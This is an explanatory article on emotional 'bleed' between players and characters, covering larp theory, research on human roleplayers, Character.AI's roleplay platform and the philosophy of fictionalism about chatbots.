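# Emotional bleed between user and character in sustained AI roleplay

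## What is bleed, and what is sustained AI roleplay?

Bleed is the passing of emotions, ideas, habits or relationships between a player and the character they play. The term comes from roleplaying gamers, especially players of larp (live-action roleplay), in which people physically act out characters together, usually for a set time such as an evening or a weekend. A player who drives home from a larp still angry about a betrayal in the story is experiencing bleed. So is a player whose bad week at work turns a cheerful character sullen. Some players avoid bleed, while others seek it out. Bowman (2022), in *Bleed*, treats it as neutral in itself: whether people call an episode good or bad depends on their circumstances and the habits of their gaming community.

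In AI roleplay, a person and a language model carry on an ongoing fictional exchange. The person types what their own character says and does, and the model replies as another character, and often as the narrator and everyone else in the scene. The roleplay is sustained when the same person returns to the same story or character for weeks or months, though there is no agreed minimum. The theory of bleed was developed around games between people, and it applies to AI roleplay only to the extent that the two activities work alike.

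### The magic circle and alibi

Suppose an accountant plays a tyrant at a weekend larp and sends three other characters to the gallows. Their players shout, beg and weep, but an hour later all four eat supper together, and nobody holds the hangings against the accountant. Game scholars explain this with the concepts of the magic circle and alibi.

The magic circle is the boundary between play and ordinary life. A death sentence inside it applies only to the characters. Bowman relates the circle to the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of frames, the understandings people share about what kind of situation they are in. Bowman describes bleed as material from one frame spilling into another, which would mean the circle is porous.

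Alibi is the agreement that players will not judge one another for what their characters do. Hugaas's 2024 article *Bleed and Identity* describes it as a social contract that players often make without noticing, and that shows in remarks such as "that was my character, not me". It has limits, since a few players abuse it to do things that nobody should do in a game or outside one. Hugaas also argues that alibi makes people less defensive of their self-image, so a shy person can try being loud and perhaps keep some of that loudness after the game.

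Writers on larp, including Bowman, also use "alibi" to mean the psychological distance between player and character. This distance shrinks when the two have similar traits, backgrounds or troubles, which larpers call playing close to home. A player can have the agreement without much distance. For example, a newly divorced player whose character is also newly divorced may have the group's full forgiveness but almost no distance from the character. It is clearer to use "alibi" only for the agreement and "distance" for the psychological separation.

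### How one word became a family of terms

Emily Care Boss, a game designer, introduced the term "bleed" in 2007 in a talk on romance and gender in games at Ropecon, a Finnish roleplaying convention. The jeepform collective, a group of designers that included Boss, then defined bleed online and wrote scenarios meant to produce it. For some years the term mostly referred to emotion. Markus Montola brought it into academic research through his 2010 interviews with players of two harrowing scenarios, and other theorists then broadened it. Whitney "Strix" Beltrán applied it to personality in 2012, Bowman to thoughts, relationships and physical states in 2013 and 2015, and Jonaya Kemper to relief from the effects of marginalisation in 2017.

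In 2010, Waern extended the study of bleed to romances in which no human plays the other character, which makes the work especially relevant to AI. In *I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!*, Waern examined blog and forum comments by players of *Dragon Age*, a single-player computer game in which the player can court other characters, and concluded that the game sometimes produced an experience similar to bleed. However, writers scripted the *Dragon Age* characters' lines beforehand, while a language model composes new ones in response to the user.

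By the 2020s, the field had identified many types of bleed but had little idea how they fit together. Hugaas's model organizes them into basic components and the larger complexes they form. It keeps two directions, bleed-in from player to character and bleed-out from character to player.

Bleed has emotional, memetic and procedural components. Emotional bleed is the spillover of feelings, and it is what most players mean when they just say "bleed". Memetic bleed is the spillover of ideas, opinions and convictions. Its name comes from the older sense of "meme", a unit of culture that people copy from one another. Procedural bleed involves physical habits, such as a soldier's posture that a player keeps after the game.

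Hugaas counts four complexes:

- Relationship bleed is the spillover of aspects of a social relationship. The type that theorists discuss most is romantic bleed, in which characters' love affects what the players feel, or the other way round.
- Emancipatory bleed occurs when players from marginalised groups experience, through their characters, some liberation from that marginalisation.
- Ego bleed is the spillover of fragments of personality, including the qualities of archetypes, the recurring figures such as the hero that the psychoanalyst Carl Jung believed all people share.
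- Identity bleed, Hugaas's own addition, covers effects on a player's sense of self. It takes in ego bleed and reaches further, to matters such as gender and social role.

Distinguishing these types helps separate a complex into its parts. A crush that outlasts a larp may consist of a feeling, a belief that the other person is unusually trustworthy and a habit of sitting close, which may fade at different speeds. Hugaas admits that the types can't be sorted cleanly, because few are wholly basic or wholly complex. The article provides a vocabulary built on earlier theory, but it gathers no new data and doesn't estimate how often any type occurs.

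Hugaas also distinguishes between bleed and conscious reasoning from experience. A player who dreads public speaking may give a speech in character, notice that it went well and conclude "I can speak in public". This conclusion changes how players see themselves, but Hugaas writes that some changes of this kind involve no bleed.

### The bleed perception threshold

Some players report strong bleed at every event, and others say they have never had any. Hugaas doubts that anyone is exempt, because people never stop forming their sense of self. Someone who reports no bleed has more likely had bleed too weak to notice. Hugaas calls the point at which bleed becomes noticeable the bleed perception threshold and compares it with the threshold of hearing. A sound can be present but unheard because it is faint, because another sound covers it, or because the listener's hearing has declined with age.

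The threshold for noticing bleed varies from person to person and, for one person, with time and situation, so a player might notice bleed during a larp, lose sight of it for a while afterwards and then notice it again. The threshold probably varies by type of bleed too. Hugaas thinks that emotional bleed is the easiest to notice and that procedural bleed often goes unnoticed, since people are seldom aware of their own bodily routines. Beliefs about oneself may also affect the threshold, because someone who takes pride in never bleeding has a reason not to notice it.

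This is plausible, but self-reports can't test it. A microphone can register a sound that nobody in the room heard, but researchers have no such instrument for bleed and rely on what players say about themselves. A player who reports bleed counts as above the threshold and one who reports none counts as below it, so no answer can contradict the claim that everybody bleeds. Hugaas lists a scale of bleed intensity among the tasks for future work, but a self-reported scale would have the same problem. Players can also report bleed that didn't occur, for example by blaming a game for a low mood caused by poor sleep.

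A sound test for unnoticed bleed must look for changes without asking people about them. Researchers might compare a player's ordinary messages from before and after a long game with those of people who did not play. AI roleplay is easier to study this way than larp because the platform usually stores every line of both characters' dialogue.

### How AI roleplay works

Character.AI is the most prominent platform for this kind of play. Anyone can create a character there by filling in a form similar to a tabletop game's character sheet. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) reports that only a name and a greeting are required, while a tagline, a description and a longer definition are optional. The definition can run to 32,000 characters of text. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected data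 on millions of characters between July 2024 and January 2025 and found that 33% had a long description and only 4% had a definition. Many characters therefore start with little more than a name and a greeting, and the model generates the rest during play.

The greeting sets the opening scene for both the user and the model, and creators often use it to give the user a part as well. In one of the most popular greetings, the user wakes in a rustic bed in the quarters of an exploration troop. Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings and found that they often portray the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. Kieserman and colleagues examined 2,468 characters, some very popular and some drawn at random, and found many in which the user holds a dependent position, such as the character's assistant. Both studies analysed what creators wrote when they set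 up a character, not the chats that followed, in which users can reverse these roles.

Once the scene is open, the user types a line of speech or action. The system gives the model the character sheet, anything the user has entered about their own character (platforms call this a persona), and as much of the earlier conversation as the model can handle. The model uses these to generate the AI character's next lines.

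A user who dislikes a reply can have the model generate another, called rerolling, or rewrite the reply by hand and continue as though the character had said it. The media scholar Lamerichs (2023), in *Character.ai and Chatbots as the Next Step in Fandom*, describes spending hours correcting a chatbot of Saru, a *Star Trek: Discovery* character, only for it to repeat similar mistakes about his past and relationships. Models have improved a great deal since then, but users can still replace a character's words, which larp players cannot do to one another.

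Continuity depends on memory. In a long story, the early scenes can drop out of the text that the model works from, and the AI character then "forgets" them. Platforms offer partial remedies. The software listing *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* records that in late 2026 Character.AI had memory pins, which let users mark what the system should keep. Users can also remind the character themselves, and they are often the ones who remember a months-long story best.

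Ask and Sihvonen (2025) argue in *Roleplay with chatbots on character.ai* that Character.AI is best understood as an open-world, text-based roleplaying game that runs on storylines its users create. They studied the platform ethnographically from 2022 to 2024, focusing on chatbots of Simon "Ghost" Riley, a soldier from *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II* who had gained an unexpected following among women and queer fans. The game has no explicit rules and no way to win. Its structure comes from the limits of the technology, including the chatbot's short memory, and from the conventions of fan fiction and romance, such as the inn with only one free bed. Players arrive already attached to the character from other media, and they learn by trial and error what the chatbot can do.

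A study of one character's fans cannot show how typical such play is, but Kieserman and colleagues provide broader support. Besides the character sheets, they analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users and found that the two leading uses were intimate roleplay and exploring stories, whereas press coverage had led readers to expect a search for companionship. People who post on Reddit are probably keener than the average user, but the character sheets support the same conclusion. Larp theory is therefore a reasonable starting point, although scholars can still dispute whether an exchange with no second player is fully shared fiction.

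### How many people play, and for how long

Character.AI's owner sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the newest usage figures in a sworn declaration the next day. According to the declaration, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, about 12 million people use the service each month, and active users spend an average of about 120 minutes a day there, though "usage varies widely". The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives earlier figures of 20 million users and 80 minutes, from when Karandeep Anand ran the company.

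These figures are too imprecise to show that the user base has become smaller and more devoted. Starting in October 2025, the company restricted and eventually ended open-ended chat for users under 18, and Rijo points out that it is unclear from the filing whether the new figures date from before or after the change. An average can also hide a small group who play for most of the day. The worst gap for the study of bleed is that nobody has published how many users stay with one character for months rather than trying a new one every night.

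People also roleplay with AI outside Character.AI. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* cites a study by the model gateway OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which roleplay accounted for more text than programming among users of open AI models in 2025. Because a few heavy players can produce a lot of text, this doesn't show how many people roleplay.

Long stories also depend on the company that hosts them staying in business. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned users that it would wind the platform down unless it found a buyer who would keep it running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2 December 2026) reports that it found one, and that adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner, but the accounts of under-18s will not transfer. The court will consider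 the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### An apprentice and a mentor

An invented case helps distinguish the types. Ruth works in a hospital billing office and is hard of hearing. Every evening for three months, she spends about an hour in a story set in a bookbinder's workshop in an imaginary port. She plays Wil, a seventeen-year-old apprentice, and the model generates the lines of Brandt, the old binder who is teaching him. Her daily playing time is about half the average in Adams's declaration, but it adds up to some 90 hours, more than several weekend larps combined.

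Bleed enters Ruth's life from both Wil, the character she plays, and Brandt, the character she talks to. It also passes from her life into the story.

| What passes | Type of bleed | Direction | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth quarrels with her manager, and that evening Wil snaps at Brandt | Emotional | Bleed-in | Ruth's life into the fiction |
| Wil ruins a commission, and Ruth is still ashamed at breakfast | Emotional | Bleed-out | From her own character |
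| Wil's cheek turns up in Ruth's banter with colleagues | Ego | Bleed-out | From her own character |
| After weeks of playing Wil, Ruth comes to see herself as someone who makes things | Identity | Bleed-out | From her own character |
| Everyone in the workshop signs, and Ruth stops feeling awkward about asking for captions in meetings | Emancipatory | Bleed-out | From her own character |
| Brandt's rule never to judge a binding before the glue is dry becomes Ruth's view of decisions in general | Memetic | Bleed-out | From the AI character |
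| Ruth's emails take on Brandt's clipped phrasing | Procedural, if a writing habit counts | Bleed-out | From the AI character |
| Ruth misses Brandt on a weekend away and finds her manager cold by comparison | Relationship | Bleed-out | From the AI character |

Some effects of those three months don't fit in any row of the table. Ruth now knows what a kettle stitch is, which is ordinary learning. She also sleeps less because she plays until midnight, but a gripping novel could have kept her up just as late.

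If an interviewer asked Ruth about bleed, she would probably mention the shame at breakfast and missing Brandt. She might not mention the emails, because a colleague noticed them and she didn't. A study that relied on her account would record two or three effects and miss the rest, and it could not distinguish her from a user who had experienced only those two or three.

The rows that start from Brandt are the hardest for the theory to explain. Hugaas's working definition concerns what spills over between a player and a character, which most plainly means a character the player plays, and Ruth does not play Brandt. In a larp another human would play him, and theorists would call the effect relationship bleed between two people. Here Ruth has taken a maxim from generated text, much as she might have taken it from a podcast, so being in a role may not have made any difference. If the maxim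 took hold because Wil had to live by it for weeks, ruining bindings whenever he forgot it, that would suggest the role did matter.

Rerolling and editing make the routes even harder to tell apart. Suppose Ruth's late father seldom praised anyone, and in the first weeks she cuts back Brandt's compliments until he sounds much like her father. In the third month Brandt tells Wil that a binding "will do", and Ruth cries. She would say that Brandt moved her, but much of what came out of the fiction that night had entered it from her own life, through edits she may no longer remember. If the platform kept the original replies alongside her edited ones, a researcher could see how much of Brandt came from her.

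## What does research on human roleplayers show about bleed?

Researchers have studied bleed in human roleplayers since about 2010, mostly by interviewing people who play often. The interviews leave little doubt that bleed can be strong, and that players both treasure it and suffer from it. They are less useful for identifying its causes, because most players chose their own games and characters, and researchers didn't follow similar people who did not play.

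### Strong bleed after a few hours

Bleed can develop from a scenario lasting only a few hours. In *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (2010), Montola interviewed 15 players of two short scenarios designed to make players feel terrible. Ten had played *Gang Rape*, which takes about two hours. Its players describe the assault aloud, without touching, and the attackers' players must hold eye contact with the victim's player and may not pause or repeat themselves. The other five played *The Journey*, a three-hour story in which four people cross a ruined world and eventually kill and eat one of the group.

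Most of the players reported physical reactions. One was still shaking at lunch afterwards. Another sweated throughout the game and felt freezing cold by the end, and a third nearly vomited over a mutilated body that existed only in the story.

Montola calls bleed direct when the player's feelings resemble the character's. In *The Journey*, the player of a cowed husband was afraid to look at the man who dominated his character, and stayed somewhat afraid of that man's player long after the game. Indirect bleed is a feeling that the character doesn't share, such as a player's guilt over the acts of a remorseless character. In *Gang Rape*, a man playing one of the attackers was disgusted by what he had come up with. This reaction depended on him keeping his own values while his character violated them.

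Nearly all the players were glad they had played. Many felt unusually close to the people they had played with, including those who played their characters' enemies, and several thought they had learned something about peer pressure or powerlessness. One said that playing *Gang Rape* had helped them reflect on a real occasion when someone pressured them into sex.

*The Journey* had the worse failures. One player, whom Montola did not interview, quit early on. Another cried through much of the game, took breaks to calm their breathing, and still hated it when interviewed. Nobody regretted playing *Gang Rape*, although its subject is more shocking. Its players had to read the whole booklet before starting, while players of *The Journey* discovered its content as they played. That may explain the difference, but 15 people across two very different games are too few to confirm this. People who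 read the *Gang Rape* booklet and declined to play were not in the sample, so the absence of regret applies only to those who knew what was coming and wanted it. Montola also interviewed most players within a week, too soon to learn which effects lasted for months.

### Does longer play mean more bleed?

For *Social Conflict in Role-Playing Communities* (2013), Bowman interviewed 30 roleplayers, 20 from the United States and 10 from Europe, who between them played larps, tabletop games and online games. Fourteen said that long-term play makes people more attached to their characters. One man had grieved for a year after his first character died.

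The case most like AI roleplay was a vampire game that people played by typing to one another on IRC, an early internet chat system. Stef Howsare, who helped run it, said that some players were in character "most of the day, every day". When Howsare's character seized power in the story, Howsare received death threats. Howsare also recalled two players who threatened suicide, one after a character's death and the other after a relationship between characters ended. These are one organiser's recollections of an unusually absorbing game, and they cannot show whether the game caused the despair or gave people already in despair somewhere to express it.

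Bowman warns against reading the counts as rates. The interviewees raised most topics themselves, so someone who never mentioned long-term play might still have agreed about it. They also described things they had seen happen to others. Most importantly, the figure of 14 counts people who believe that attachment grows with time and doesn't measure attachment itself.

For *Bleed in Dungeons & Dragons*, Scholte Albers and de Wit recruited 42 players of the tabletop fantasy roleplaying game from online communities in which people play by text, voice or video. Each volunteer created a new character, played it for three months and kept track of the hours. At the end, they all filled in a questionnaire measuring bleed, immersion (how absorbed they were in the game) and self-presence (how far they experienced the character as themselves).

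Hours of play made no detectable difference to bleed in either direction. Immersion and self-presence together accounted for 41% of the variation in bleed-out and 17% in bleed-in. Scholte Albers and de Wit conclude that bleed depends on how deeply people engage, not on how long they play.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Everyone played for the same three months and answered once, so the study cannot show whether bleed grew during that time. The analysis also held immersion constant when testing the effect of hours played. If longer play deepens immersion, and immersion increases bleed, this would hide part of the effect of hours. The result is still evidence against the simple idea that every extra hour adds a little more bleed.

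It may also be compatible with what Bowman heard. Most of Bowman's stories about long games describe players who were devastated when a character died or a relationship between characters ended. Scholte Albers and de Wit did not measure how attached players were to their characters or take those characters away. Months of play could make the end of the story far more painful without changing everyday bleed much.

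### Playing someone like yourself

Larp theorists generally expect more bleed when a character resembles the player, because there is less distance between them. The Dungeons & Dragons study helps test this because Scholte Albers and de Wit randomly assigned players to create a character with a personality close to their own, one with traits they wished they had, or one that was their opposite. The table gives the average bleed scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

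| Character's personality | Players | Bleed-in | Bleed-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the player's | 18 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| The player's ideal | 13 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Opposite to the player's | 11 | 3.22 | 3.49 |

Bleed-out was higher the less characters resembled their players, which is the reverse of what larp theory predicts. The top and bottom rows differ by about four-fifths of a standard deviation. That would be a large effect, but the two groups had only 11 and 18 people. Character type accounted for 11% of the variation in bleed-out. (The article's discussion gives the figure as 41%, but in its results that figure is for immersion and self-presence.) Bleed-in hardly differed between the groups.

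One possible explanation is that players with very different characters have more new behavior to pick up, since a blunt person who plays another blunt person learns no new way of behaving. Another is that they may notice bleed more easily. If a timid player snaps at a colleague after three months as a barbarian, the source seems obvious, whereas a timid player with a timid character would see nothing unusual in staying quiet. Scholte Albers and de Wit acknowledge this second possibility, and a questionnaire cannot rule it out.

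The players' written comments make the scores harder to interpret. Some players whose characters were similar to them felt "very vulnerable and exposed", which sounds like the loss of distance that larp theorists describe. Several players with opposite characters found them unnatural to play. Players might feel more exposed during the game when a character is like them, but show clearer effects afterwards when it is different.

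Other evidence doesn't resolve this. Scholte Albers and de Wit report that a 2024 study by Holmes and colleagues found no link between spillover and how similar players thought they were to their characters. But those players had designed their characters freely, and the analysis combined both directions of bleed into one score. The Dungeons & Dragons study used random assignment, which avoids the problem of free design. However, its players based their characters on a Myers-Briggs-style personality test, a kind that many psychologists reject, and nobody checked three months later whether the characters had kept their assigned personalities.

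### Romance and troubles from outside the game

Some of the strongest accounts of bleed involve romance. Three of Bowman's interviewees said that continually playing an intimate relationship could give players real feelings, and six had seen jealousy when someone's partner became intimate with another character in a game. One player discovered a secret affair within the story, punched another player hard enough to leave a bruise that lasted weeks, and took months to stop feeling betrayed. Six interviewees knew of people who had met through roleplaying and later married.

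It is hard to tell how much of this is bleed, because two people who spend every other weekend confiding and flirting might also fall in love through another shared hobby, such as a choir. To isolate the effect of the roles, researchers would need to compare pairs who played lovers with pairs who spent as much time together in other roles, and nobody has done so.

Players also bring troubles from their own lives into the game. Five of Bowman's interviewees had seen or experienced a game event triggering a reaction to past trauma, which intensified the player's response to the scene. Eight described players who took out their everyday frustrations in the game. Both patterns begin with bleed-in, and the first can become a loop if the intensified scene stirs up the trauma again.

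A dull or constrained life can also make bleed stronger, even without trauma. Between 2016 and 2019, an ethnographer played in four large larps in Italy and Spain, interviewed participants and collected diaries that seven of them kept in the week after one event. Bleed was stronger in people who felt a sharp contrast between the game and their daily lives. They missed the game's world and its rules as well as their characters. After *Demetra*, a larp in which women held the power and opened doors for men, one man waited at a door for a woman to open it while she waited for him. The day after a western-themed larp, the ethnographer and a fellow player heard a bang outside a café and reached for guns they were no longer wearing.

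One of the larpers felt no bleed from her character. She had played a simple fighter, and when the fighter died she cheerfully said goodbye. She thought coming back from a character was harder when it touched on the player's own life and old injuries. Her explanation agrees with larp theory but conflicts with the average results of the Dungeons & Dragons questionnaire. The two may concern different things, since she was talking about how hard it is to let go of a character, and the questionnaire covered everything from lingering moods to self-acceptance.

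The ethnographer distinguished four ways people returned from a larp, with bleed that was absent, compensatory, cathartic or delayed. Delayed bleed is a problem for other research because a questionnaire at the end of a game would record it as absent.

There is less evidence about what lowers bleed. Some of Montola's players said they could deliberately adjust how attached they were during a scene. Fourteen of Bowman's interviewees recommended getting to know other players out of character, and one admitted to assuming at first that people were like their characters. Eleven recommended taking time away from the game. This advice comes from experienced players and may well be sound, but nobody has compared groups who followed it with groups who didn't.

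### What players gain

Some benefits are small and practical. One woman in the ethnographer's study had played a visitor to a town full of strangers, any of whom might offer her a story. Shortly afterwards, at a work event, she bantered easily with a man she had just met, and later realised that she was still treating every approach as an invitation to play. Another larper played a stubborn, impulsive character who jumped at every opportunity, and began to do the same in her own life.

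Players in all three groups of the Dungeons & Dragons study described similar changes. One player, whose character was an ideal self, became more confident about saying no. Another, whose character was similar to the player, watched the character succeed despite a flaw they shared and thought "maybe I can do it, too". A third, whose character was the player's opposite, gained some self-confidence but didn't enjoy the process.

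Bleed can also help players reach feelings they have repressed. *Losing and Finding Oneself*, by Bowman, Lukka and Baird, describes *Superrealism*, a larp that Lukka designed, in which people play to music without speaking. A player starts with little more than a picture, a name and three suggestive words. Baird found that the game brought up repressed grief connected with being queer and allowed her to work through it. Bowman played the same larp and reflected more philosophically on how much a person's sense of self depends on their surroundings. Both wrote their accounts more than two years later. The accounts show that a character with very little detail can have great personal meaning for a player, but two researchers who specialise in transformative roleplay are not typical players.

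These benefits deserve the same scepticism as the harms. A person may grow more confident over three months for many reasons, and without a comparison group of non-players, we can't tell what the game contributed. Some of the changes may not be bleed either. The player who learned to say no described considering what the character would do, which is closer to the conscious reasoning that Hugaas distinguishes from bleed.

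Bowman's and Montola's samples can't show whether bleed does more good than harm, because the balance between good and bad stories depends heavily on whom researchers asked and what they asked about. Bowman was studying conflict and asked for examples of bleed that had hurt people or their groups. Montola recruited at events whose visitors seek out intense games.

### Hormones, effort and the sense of self

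Leonard and Thurman (2018), in *Bleed-out on the Brain*, try to explain how feelings between characters become feelings between players. Suppose two characters hold a gate together against an attacking army. The stress makes the players' bodies release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and the players trust each other more. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, strengthens the association between the pleasure of each small victory and the companion. Neither process distinguishes between the companion's character and player.

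The players can then misinterpret what they feel. In one experiment, men who met a female researcher on a rickety bridge were more likely to phone her afterwards than men who met her on a safe one. The usual explanation is that they mistook fear for attraction. A larper whose heart is racing from a battle may similarly think the other player caused the feeling.

Hostility could develop in a comparable way. Leonard and Thurman cite an experiment in which people played a computerised game of catch until the other, program-controlled players stopped throwing them the ball. People showed more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that also responds to the distress of physical pain, when they were left out. A larper whose character is shunned may feel something similar, lash out at the players responsible and then avoid them, which removes the chance to make peace over supper.

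Players could in principle prevent all this by reminding themselves which feelings belong to the character. Leonard and Thurman argue that this takes self-control, which weakens as people make decisions, restrain their emotions and manage how they appear to others. Larpers do all of this for hours, so they should become more prone to bleed-out as the day goes on. Scholte Albers and de Wit explain their results in the same way, arguing that an unfamiliar personality takes more effort to play, which leaves less for keeping the roles apart.

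Leonard and Thurman based this account on experiments on other activities, not on measurements of larpers' hormones, brain activity or self-control. Later replications cast doubt on some of those experiments. A large replication in 2020 found no general effect of oxytocin on trust, and replications across many laboratories in 2016 and 2021 found that demanding tasks barely reduce self-control. Misattribution is the most useful part of the account because it depends on neither claim, only on a player being stirred up and unsure why.

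Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned the brains of trained actors as they answered hypothetical questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as Romeo or Juliet. When they answered in character, activity fell in parts of the frontal lobe that are involved in thinking about oneself. *The “Who” System of the Human Brain* (2020) discusses acting under the heading of self-suppression. The 2019 scans covered only the performance, so they don't show whether this drop in activity makes actors more open to a character's influence, and the actors may have returned entirely to normal a minute later.

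Psychological experiments come closer to measuring bleed itself. According to *Could Acting Training Improve Social Cognition and Emotional Control?* (2020), people who had adopted another person's perspective afterwards described their own traits and memories in ways more like that person's. *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* (2026) reports an experiment by Batson and colleagues in which people who tried to empathise with a fictional character felt more overlap with that character. These experiments measured a shift in the self, or in how people rated it, after a brief imagination exercise. We can only guess whether months of roleplay produce a larger or more lasting shift.

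### Bleed as a loss of balance

Hugaas's newer work is about what people do once bleed has begun. In *Bleed as Intrapersonal Conflict*, a 2026 article in the International Journal of Role-Playing, he compares bleed to a disturbance of homeostasis, the steady state the body maintains in things like temperature and fluid balance.

An atheist who plays a devout priest for a weekend might find herself moved by the prayers. In Hugaas's model, this experience disturbs her psychological balance. She registers the disturbance, consciously or not, and compares it with her established beliefs about herself. If the mismatch is large enough, she responds. She may reject the experience, perhaps by rereading arguments against religion, and return to roughly where she started. Or she may integrate it by exploring faith, and settle into a new balance that includes part of the priest. She can also do both,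 for example by dismissing the doctrine but keeping fifteen minutes of silence a day.

The model helps explain why the same game can leave one player unchanged and another transformed. It also suggests that discomfort after a game isn't necessarily a sign of damage, since players may feel unsettled while they work out what to keep. But Hugaas presents it as theory and has not tested it on players. It would be hard to refute, because under the model a player who returns to her old self and a player who changes have both recovered their balance. It also fits pleasant bleed poorly. The woman who bantered with a stranger at her work event had no conflict to resolve, and she noticed the bleed only after the conversation ended.

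Hugaas suggests that people who recover from one disturbance may recover more easily from the next, so experienced players might handle bleed better than beginners. Researchers could test this by following the same beginners through several games and keeping track of those who quit. Comparing veterans with beginners would not be enough, because people who found bleed unbearable may have quit before becoming veterans.

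### Is there a validated way to measure bleed?

Researchers still have no agreed, validated scale for measuring bleed. Two questionnaires exist, and both are at an early stage. Scholte Albers and de Wit wrote one of them because they knew of no other, and three experienced players reviewed it. It covers bleed-in and bleed-out in emotions, social life, thinking and behaviour.

The bleed-out half of the questionnaire worked better, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. This statistic measures how closely people's answers to related questions agree, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. The bleed-in half scored only 0.66, and its questions did not group together well. The weak results for bleed-in may therefore reflect problems with the questionnaire as much as the players' experiences.

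Holmes and colleagues developed the other questionnaire, which measures what they call cognitive permeation. Their first analysis suggested that all the questions measured one thing, but their second separated the equivalents of bleed-in and bleed-out, much as bleed theory would predict. Scholte Albers and de Wit hope to work with them on a single validated measure. In a 2026 article, Hugaas still describes developing robust tools as future work.

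A scale can produce consistent answers and still measure something other than bleed, such as enthusiasm for roleplaying. One question in the Dungeons & Dragons study is whether acting out a character's movements makes the player feel more connected with the character. That sounds more like immersion than bleed, and such overlap could make the link between the two look stronger than it is. To validate the scale, researchers would also need evidence other than self-reports, such as changes that friends or colleagues notice.

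Using the scale for AI roleplay would also require rewriting parts of it. One item is about whether the respondent came to dislike another player because that player's character was unpleasant. This doesn't apply to a user whose only partner is a language model, because there is no other player.

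## Is it still bleed when no human plays the other character?

It is still bleed if the user plays a character and treats the exchange as a story. Bleed is defined as passing between a player and a character, so it does not require a second player. The earliest evidence comes from Waern's study of *Dragon Age*, whose players courted characters that no human was playing.

Waern gathered 62 forum and blog entries about the game's romances, stopping when new entries revealed no new kinds of attachment. The entries come from people who felt strongly enough to post, so they show what such attachment can be like but not how common it is. One player's elf slept with a character called Zevran while she was courting Alistair, the illegitimate son of a king, and the player had trouble sleeping that night. Another started the game again with a new heroine and couldn't let her flirt with Alistair because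 it felt like making a move on a friend's boyfriend, even though the player knew Alistair had never met the first heroine in the new story. A third opened a newspaper, saw a picture of Zevran with another man and felt a glimmer of jealousy.

The sleepless player felt guilty on behalf of the elf, who had committed the betrayal. This is bleed-out from the player's own character. Waern thinks the game's design encourages this. The heroine has no voice and is mostly at the edge of the screen. Players choose her lines from a list in which many options have the same effect, so they can pick whatever suits the person they imagine. They give the heroine parts of themselves, and the romance then affects those parts.

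In one case that fits less well, a straight man played a female mage who pursued Alistair, but he identified with Alistair, whose awkward joking reminded him of his own youth. Whatever he took from the game came from the character his mage was courting. Ruth related to Brandt, the old bookbinder in the invented example, in the same way.

Waern compares the players' feelings to teenagers' crushes on stars, a fairly safe kind of romance for people who aren't ready for a real one, and concludes that the game lets people fall in love "safely and just a little". But a teenager with a crush on a singer isn't playing a character, so "bleed" would be the wrong word for the players' feelings if they were only crushes like these.

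*Dragon Age* is also plainly a work of fiction. Bleed requires a boundary between fiction and life, so whether AI roleplay can produce it depends on whether users treat AI characters as fictional. Several philosophers argue that users do treat them that way.

### The fictionalist argument

Philosophers call this view fictionalism about chatbots. It builds on Kendall Walton's 1990 book *Mimesis as Make-Believe*, which treats novels, plays and films as grown-up relatives of children's games. In a game of doctors, a cup used as a stethoscope is a prop, an object that guides what the players imagine. Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot* is a prop too. It directs readers to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader who denies this has misunderstood the book.

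A prop in a game of make-believe doesn't need an author. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that an actor could stab Caesar with a banana, whatever the farmer intended it for. Walton imagined cracks in a rock that spell out a story about three bears, which people could enjoy even if they knew that nobody had written it. Generated text can be a prop in the same way. On widely held theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless because the program has no intention to communicate. Mallory accepts this but argues that the output still has meaning within a game of make-believe, so users aren't confused when they read it as speech.

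The next step in the argument is to explain why people have feelings about something they know is unreal. Walton calls these feelings "quasi-emotions", which come from imagining something instead of believing it. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a horror film about snakes. The viewer really feels afraid but stays seated because they don't believe that a snake is nearby. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a genuine emotion. Some think it is genuine but irrational, and others think it is about the actual snakes that the film brings to mind.

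Lastly, fictionalists have to show that users do engage in make-believe. Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Writers on technology later named the ELIZA effect after the program.

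Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably also have believed she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. She could have wanted privacy while typing about personal matters without believing any of this. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, but grants that Weizenbaum was there and had his own reasons for describing her as he did.

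Mallory's choice between belief and make-believe leaves out a third possibility, reflex. Someone who apologises to a chair after bumping into it neither believes nor pretends that the chair has feelings. The secretary's embarrassment might have been a reflex too, and so might some of what users feel towards chatbots. The case for make-believe is stronger for AI roleplay than for chatbots in general, because roleplayers choose a character, describe a tavern and write what they do there, whereas Mallory has to explain how people deal with ticket-booking systems and pocket calculators.

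Fictionalism also doesn't establish that a feeling someone has during a story continues afterwards. A filmgoer's fear of snakes may be gone by the time they reach the car park, in which case there was no bleed. *New currents*, a fan-studies article about Character.AI, quotes the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan's view that emotions from make-believe "may carry over to the real world". Her view allows for bleed but doesn't explain why emotions last after some scenes and not others.

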